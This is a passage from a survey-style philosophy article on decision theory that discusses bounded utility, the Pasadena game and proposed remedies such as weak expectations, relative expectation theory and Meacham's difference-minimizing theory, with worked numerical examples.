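Russell and Isaacs give the best available reply to the complaint that nothing independent supports a bound, but they are not sure that they should accept their own conclusion ("To be honest, we're not sure what to think"). They discuss an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Methuselah says he would take any chance of extra life, however small, over a guaranteed dollar if the number of extra years were large enough. This seems perfectly sane. But if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, his utility must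 be unbounded, and someone could then exploit him as the stranger exploited Lin.

### Tastes and probabilities

In his essay on Jeffrey, which is about the St Petersburg game, Hájek also objects that decision theory does not normally dictate tastes. In Jeffrey's theory, it is not a mistake in reasoning to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. It would be strange for a theory that permits this to forbid someone from valuing every extra year of life equally. Limits on actual people's desires would not justify the bound either. Russell and Isaacs argue that a theory of rationality should also cover merely possible people whose desires have no limit, and they agree with Nover and Hájek that it is far from clear that actual people's desires are limited.

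A defender can reply that a bound is a condition of coherence. The laws of probability require an agent's opinions to fit together but don't determine what those opinions should be. A bound would likewise constrain the overall pattern of an agent's tastes while leaving the agent free to value anything more than anything else. The reply needs an argument that unbounded utility is incoherent, and Lin's story is the strongest candidate.

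Hájek's other difficulty concerns probabilities. Jeffrey's theory derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, but the probabilities are unique only if the utilities are unbounded both above and below. Otherwise, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the preferences equally well. So if rationality required a bound, the theory would imply that no rational agent could have precise probabilities. Jeffrey welcomed imprecise probabilities for human beings, but Hájek finds it implausible that rationality should demand them. This is a reason not to combine a bound with Jeffrey's theory, but it doesn't count against bounds in general, since Savage's axioms imply a bound and still determine a unique set of probabilities.

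### At what level?

Sprenger and Heesen do not try to justify a particular level for the bound, since they allow rational agents to differ about very large gains and losses. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the level is arbitrary, since decision theory does not prescribe how much people should like music either. But an agent must still accept the consequences of its level.

McGee thought it unreasonable to require a bound, despite his Dutch book argument. He argued that if an agent's utility is bounded, there must be some future date such that the agent would give up a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs note that this assumes the bar adds the same amount of utility whatever the agent's future holds, but they still find the preference weird.

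Raising the bound postpones McGee's date but brings back some of Aumann's problem. Suppose, for example, that a life with T happy years has a utility of 1 − 2^(−T/H), which rises towards a ceiling of 1 and is halfway there after H years. Suppose also that a treat today always adds as much utility as the first happy day of the life.

| H, in years | Smallest chance of a nearly endless happy life that outweighs a certain 100 happy years | When a further thousand happy years become worth less than the treat |
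|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 | after about 1,600 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 15 | after about 18,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 14,400 | after about 18.5 million years |

An agent with H = 100 is cautious about gambling with an ordinary life but soon becomes almost indifferent to extra years as life gets longer. An agent with H = 1,000,000 cares about the distant future but would give up a happy century for a 1 in 14,000 chance of something far longer. Neither would take Aumann's chance of 1 in 10^100. Raising H gradually reduces the indifference but increases the willingness to gamble, and no bound avoids both entirely.

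### When moral value adds up

A bound has a further drawback for people who think that moral value is additive. Wilkinson considers those who hold that a life has the same value whenever and wherever it occurs, and that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it. He argues that if they also rank options by expected moral value, a problem like the Pasadena game's may affect every choice they make.

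His main argument does not require anyone to offer a strange game. It models life in the distant future as a set of clusters so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster may found a new one or die out. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the number of years that all the clusters survive, added together, has no finite expected value. Wilkinson supposes that the average year is as likely to be bad as good. He then replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one that behaves in the same way, which he calls the Aquila game. A total value of v has a probability density of

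a/(b + |v|^1.5),

where a and b are positive constants. To find the expected value, we multiply this by v and integrate. For large v the result is close to a/√v, and the area under that curve is infinite. The same is true on the negative side, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, as in the Pasadena game.

Saving a child's life today would then add a fixed amount of value to every possible future, just as the Altadena game adds 1 to every Pasadena payoff. Yet expected value theory would not imply that saving the child is better than doing nothing.

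The model is speculative. Endless growth may be physically impossible, or a single disaster might be able to destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that we need only give the model some probability, because any mixture that includes the Aquila game also lacks an expected value. Good lives may also be more likely than bad ones, but he answers that a lopsided version of the game lacks an expected value too. A sceptic could still doubt that we must give any probability to a distribution with exactly this shape at enormous values. Wilkinson himself allows this doubt about the Pasadena game.

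One solution is to apply a utility function to the total value and maximise expected utility. Wilkinson discusses functions that flatten out in both directions, and a bounded function gives every option an expected utility. But if value itself is additive, the flattening amounts to sensitivity to risk and cannot mean that later lives matter less. The agent avoids risks when the total is high and seeks them when it is very low.

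Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that bounded utility changes our values even in finite cases, because the value of an extra happy life then depends on how many others there are. The agent's choices may therefore depend on how much value exists elsewhere. Suppose that a total value of v has a utility of v/(1 + |v|), which always lies between −1 and 1, and that an agent can either add 1 unit of value for certain or take an even chance of adding 3 or nothing. An agent who maximizes expected utility will choose the certain unit if the existing total is 0, but the gamble if it is 10.

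- If the rest of the universe has a total value of 0, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375. The agent should play safe.
- If the rest of the universe has a total value of −5, the figures are −0.8 and −0.75. The agent should gamble.

To decide, the agent would have to know about lives in the remote past or in distant galaxies that the decision cannot affect. Someone who maximised expected value would gamble in both cases, because 1.5 is more than 1. Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem, because only utility functions that are linear or exponential in total value make every choice independent of a fixed background, and no increasing function of either kind is bounded both above and below.

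Wilkinson does not endorse risk sensitivity, because he thinks an extension of expected value theory can compare these options without it. He also notes that the required attitude to risk would not come from the agent's own preferences, as attitudes to risk usually do. It seems better to base our attitude to risk on simple cases, where our intuitions are clear, than to choose whichever attitude makes the difficult cases manageable.

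## Can the game be valued or ranked without a bound?

Two proposals from 2008 leave utility unbounded. Kenny Easwaran values the Pasadena game at ln 2, because the average payoff over many plays is very likely to be close to that number. Mark Colyvan ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game without giving either a value. Payoffs in this section are again in units of utility, as Nover and Hájek intended.

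### The average of many plays

If someone plays an ordinary gamble many times, the average payoff approaches the expected value. *Strong and weak expectations* (Easwaran 2008) suggests that the long-run average might also constrain the value of a game that has no expected value. *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014) compares two senses in which an average can approach a number.

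- In the strong sense, the running average settles down at a number v with probability 1 as play continues.
- In the weak sense, called convergence in probability, the average of n plays is very likely to be close to v when n is large. More exactly, for every margin d above zero, the probability that the average differs from v by d or more tends to 0 as n grows.

The running average converges to a finite number in the strong sense only if that number is the expected value. The Pasadena game has no expected value, so its running average does not converge in this sense. A weak expectation requires only convergence in probability, which is less demanding. The weak expectation equals the expected value whenever a finite one exists, so a rule that values gambles at their weak expectations agrees with the standard rule on ordinary gambles.

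A theorem in probability theory gives two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for a gamble to have the weak expectation v.

1. The gamble has thin tails. This means that the chance of a gain or loss larger than x, multiplied by x, tends to 0 as x grows.
2. The truncated mean tends to v. This is the expected value that remains after we replace every gain or loss larger than x with 0.

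The Pasadena game meets both. Suppose x is at least as large as the payoff at toss n but smaller than the payoff at toss n + 1. A payoff larger than x requires n tails in a row, which has probability 1/2^n. Since x is less than 2^(n+1)/(n+1), the product of x and this probability is less than 2/(n+1), which tends to 0. In the St Petersburg game, the same product stays between 1 and 2.

For the second condition, the payoffs never get smaller in absolute value from one toss to the next, so truncating at x keeps only the first n terms of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − .... The truncated mean tends to ln 2 as x grows.

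Thin tails matter because one huge payoff can distort an average. The chance that any of n plays produces a gain or loss larger than n is at most n times the chance for a single play. With thin tails, that product tends to 0 as n grows. In the remaining cases, the total is the same as if we had truncated every payoff at n, and the average of the truncated payoffs stays close to its mean.

For the Pasadena game, this happens extremely slowly. In a million plays, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that some payoff exceeds a million in size, which by itself shifts the average by more than 1. The chance that some payoff exceeds the number of plays in size falls to 1 per cent only after about 10^28 plays.

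If play never stops, such payoffs keep coming. The chance that play n brings a gain of more than 100n shrinks roughly as 1/(n ln n), and these chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 there will be infinitely many such gains. The same is true of losses, and of any multiple in place of 100. The running average is usually near ln 2, but Easwaran proved that, with probability 1, it will eventually take both arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values.

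### From many plays to one

Easwaran argues for using this number by considering a very large number of plays. An agent who pays slightly more than ln 2 per play is very likely to end up behind, while one who pays slightly less is very likely to end up ahead. Easwaran tentatively concludes that ln 2 should also guide the price of a single play. Vallentyne and Lauwers find this compelling.

The rule handles the earlier test cases well. It values the Pasadena game at ln 2 and ranks Altadena exactly 1 unit higher. It also ranks the variant of Altadena that is worse at toss 100 above Pasadena, by 1 − 2/2^100. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of the Pasadena game and a payoff of 1,000 otherwise has a weak expectation just under 1,000, so the rule ranks it far above a sure loss of 1,000.

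The argument is hard to extend from many plays to one, because an agent who plays once gets a single payoff and no average. Even for repeated play, the argument assumes that the number of plays is fixed in advance. The running average will at some point exceed any given number, so an agent who pays 100 for each play and may stop at any time will be ahead at some point with probability 1. With an ordinary gamble, an agent who pays more than the expected value may never be ahead.

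Sprenger and Heesen object that the argument requires the agent to ignore improbable results. The average of n plays is near ln 2 with probability 1 − ε, say, and the agent must ignore the other cases. But if agents may ignore any set of results with a probability below ε, they could ignore the lowest averages instead. The remaining averages would be bounded below but not above, and their expected value would be infinite. If agents ignored the highest averages, the expected value would be minus infinity.

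The same thing happens in a single play. Ignoring gains after toss 100 and losses after toss 200 lowers the price from 0.693 to about 0.347, even though the ignored outcomes have a total probability below 1 in 2^100. Swapping the two cutoffs raises the price from 0.693 to about 1.04 instead. Sprenger and Heesen consider the reply that an agent should treat gains and losses of the same size alike when deciding what to ignore. They answer that this assumes what it was meant to prove, since it privileges one way of ignoring outcomes, just as Baker privileges one order of summation.

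A defender can correctly point out that the definition of weak expectation doesn't disregard any cases. An average can converge in probability to at most one number, and for the Pasadena game that number is ln 2. But this doesn't show that an agent should pay ln 2 to play. We can't conclude that an agent should not pay a price just because they would very likely end up behind. We also need a reason to give the unlikely cases little weight. Sprenger and Heesen's theorem gives such a reason for averaged games by assuming a bound.

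Fair exchanges cause a further problem, as this illustration (not a published result) shows. Suppose the organisers of the Pasadena game change the gains but leave the losses alone. If the first heads comes at an odd toss n, the player gets a 1 in 2^n chance of 4^n/n, and otherwise nothing, instead of a sure 2^n/n. At toss 1, an even chance of 4 replaces a sure gain of 2. At toss 3, a 1 in 8 chance of about 21.3 replaces a sure 2.67. The change doesn't affect the expected value of the prize at any toss, so an agent who knew on which toss the first heads had come would be indifferent to it.

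Yet the change halves the game's weak expectation, to about 0.347. The gains are now larger and rarer, so a truncation point that keeps losses up to toss 200 keeps gains only up to about toss 100. An agent who goes by weak expectations would give up 0.3 to avoid the change, even though the agent would consider it fair after learning any possible result of the tosses. The agent therefore violates Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle, as Lin did. So a critic can accept that ln 2 is the only value the long-run average supports and still deny that it is a coherent basis for choice.

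Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. He concludes that agents should not use it for single plays without considering further information. We can illustrate the problem with an invented game whose payoff depends on the toss n that gives the first heads. The player wins 2^n/n if n is at most 100, loses 2^n/n if n is from 101 to 18,000, and alternately wins and loses that amount for larger n. The game's weak expectation is about 0, but the player wins at least 2 unless the first 100 tosses are all tails.

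Ordinary expected values can have this kind of gap too. If we stop the invented game at toss 18,000, it has an ordinary expected value, also about 0, even though the player is nearly certain to win. Someone who accepts expected value in that case needs a different reason to reject weak expectations.

### Games without a weak expectation

Weak expectations also fail to value some games. Easwaran noted that some games have neither kind of expectation, and Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, proved that some gambles like the Pasadena game have no weak expectation. Vallentyne and Lauwers discuss a simple case, a symmetric St Petersburg game. It pays 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and imposes losses of the same sizes with the same probabilities. Because its tails are not thin, its average payoff does not converge in probability to any value. Baker's Alternating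 St Petersburg game has no weak expectation for the same reason.

A gamble can also have thin tails but fail the second condition. Vallentyne and Lauwers keep the sizes of the Pasadena payoffs but choose the signs so that the truncated mean keeps moving back and forth between 0 and 1. They suggest valuing this game at the interval from 0 to 1, so that an agent should prefer it to any sure loss but not to any sure gain of more than 1. For the symmetric St Petersburg game, however, the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity, which gives no guidance.

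A small change to the payoffs can also make the weak expectation infinite. If we raise every gain in the Pasadena game by 1 per cent and leave the losses alone, the truncated mean increases by 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...). This increase grows without limit as more tosses are included, but so slowly that it reaches 1 only at about toss 10^86. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept the infinite value. A reader who finds it absurd may doubt that ln 2 is the right price for the original game, since both values depend on what happens after extremely long runs of tails.

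### Ranking by differences

Colyvan's proposal avoids these questions by comparing options directly. Colyvan (2008), in *Relative Expectation Theory*, generalises the dominance reasoning he had defended in 2006 by weighing the differences between options by their probabilities. Suppose that state 1 has probability p₁, and that in it option A has utility a₁ and option B has utility b₁, and similarly for the other states. The relative expectation of A over B is

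p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + p₃(a₃ − b₃) + ...

If this sum converges absolutely and is positive, A is better than B. If it is 0, they are equally good. When both options have finite expected values, the sum is the difference between them, so the theory agrees with the standard one.

When Altadena and Pasadena are played with the same coin, Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena in every state. The relative expectation is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so Altadena is better by 1. The variant that is worse at toss 100 is better than Pasadena by 1 − 2/2^100, although neither dominates the other. The theory also ranks games with infinite expected values. In an example from Vallentyne and Lauwers, an altered St Petersburg game pays 0.2 less than the original if the first heads comes at toss 1 and 1 more otherwise. Its relative expectation is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so an agent holding the original game should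 pay up to 0.4 to exchange it.

This helps keep the problem from spreading. If an agent faces the same small chance of a Pasadena game whatever the agent does, and the same coin determines the payoff, the game's payoffs cancel and the agent can compare the options on their remaining differences.

But the theory cannot assign a value to the Pasadena game. To compare the game with a sure 0, we subtract 0 from each payoff, which leaves the Pasadena series. That series doesn't converge absolutely, and subtracting any other sure amount doesn't change this, so the theory doesn't rank the game above even a sure loss of a trillion. For the same reason, it cannot compare the one-in-a-million lottery with a sure loss of 1,000.

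In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham regards the Pasadena game's lack of a value as a mild problem, since it isn't obvious whether an agent should play or do nothing. Failing to rank the lottery is harder to excuse, because almost everyone would say that it is better than losing 1,000 for certain.

A more serious problem arises when two Pasadena games use separate coins, so that a state specifies the results of both. For any fixed result of the second coin, the second game's payoff is a constant, and subtracting it from every payoff of the first game leaves a series that does not converge absolutely. The relative expectation is therefore undefined, even though both games offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. The theory also cannot rank Altadena on one coin above Pasadena on another.

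Meacham reports that Colyvan and Hájek (2016), in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, suggest matching states that have the same probability. We could then pair a first heads at toss 5 of one coin with a first heads at toss 5 of the other, and Altadena would again be better by 1. Meacham objects that we don't have to describe the states this way, since the joint results of both coins also form a set of states. Also, if one coin is very slightly biased, the probabilities no longer match and the theory gives no ranking, even though such a small bias should hardly affect the choice.

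Relative expectations also require the probabilities of the states to be the same whichever option the agent chooses. Meacham gives the example of a friend who will toss a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails if you bet 2 on tails, but a fair coin if you bet only 1. The larger bet has an expected value of 2/3 and the smaller one 0, so the standard theory ranks the larger bet higher, but Colyvan's theory doesn't apply.

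### Later repairs

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine the two proposals from 2008 by taking the state-by-state difference between two options and valuing it at its weak expectation. The difference between the Pasadena game and a sure 0 then has the value ln 2, so the game again has a price. Two Pasadena games on separate coins are ranked equal, because the average payoff of each over repeated plays converges in probability to ln 2. But this method does not rank two St Petersburg games on separate coins, because the difference between them has tails in both directions that are too heavy for a weak expectation to exist.

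Bartha proposes a theory of relative utilities for comparing gambles that have no well-defined value. In reply, Colyvan and Hájek conclude that neither his theory nor relative expectation theory solves all the relevant problems. Meacham adds that Bartha's theory needs assumptions about an agent's preferences, beyond the probabilities and utilities, to yield a recommendation.

Meacham's theory stops matching options by state. It arranges the outcomes of each option from worst to best and compares the two lists at the same point in the probability distribution. Let A(x) be the utility a fraction x of the way up the first list, so that A(0.5) is the median, and let B(x) be the same for the second. The relative value of A over B is the area between the two curves,

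∫ (A(x) − B(x)) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1.

Two Pasadena games played with separate coins have identical lists, so the difference between them is 0 at every point. Altadena's list is 1 higher at every point, so Altadena is better by 1 whichever coins the games use. The theory satisfies Stochastic Dominance and ranks options equally when they have the same probabilities of the same utilities.

Meacham values the Pasadena game using a proposal that Easwaran made in 2014. It uses the limit of the truncated mean, called the principal value, and replaces the thin-tails condition with a weaker one, which ensures that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the value. The Pasadena game is again worth ln 2. Easwaran was agnostic about principal values because he lacked a principled argument for them, and Meacham says that sceptics can drop this part of the theory. Like weak expectations,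 principal values rely on truncating gains and losses at the same size, which Sprenger and Heesen called question-begging. Goodsell's symmetry principles, which also yield ln 2, are one attempt to argue directly for treating gains and losses symmetrically.

Comparing sorted lists has a drawback when a player of the St Petersburg game can go double or nothing on the result. Meacham's version of the game pays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

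| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the St Petersburg game | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Probability with double or nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The two rows differ only in that double or nothing has an even chance of paying 0, while the original game has an even chance of paying 1. Meacham's theory therefore ranks double or nothing lower by 1/2 and forbids an agent to choose it over the original game. But the extra toss is a fair bet whatever the original game pays, so this ranking is another violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Meacham accepts the result and argues that some principles plausible in finite cases fail in infinite ones. He finds it harder to believe that a rational choice could depend on anything besides the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes. Meacham reports that Vallentyne and Lauwers draw the opposite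 conclusion and reject Stochastic Dominance.

Wilkinson's *Flummoxing expectations* shows that the proposed extensions of expected utility theory often still give no ranking in cases where the right one seems obvious. In his work on the value of the future, he argues that many of them also cannot compare the options people face in practice. His alternative, Invariant Value Theory, ranks the problem cases from *Flummoxing expectations* but violates Independence, the axiom about mixing gambles. He also proves that no theory can satisfy Independence for every gamble without violating at least one of several other conditions that together seem just as plausible. Expected utility with a bound satisfies Independence for every gamble, so it must violate at least one of those conditions.
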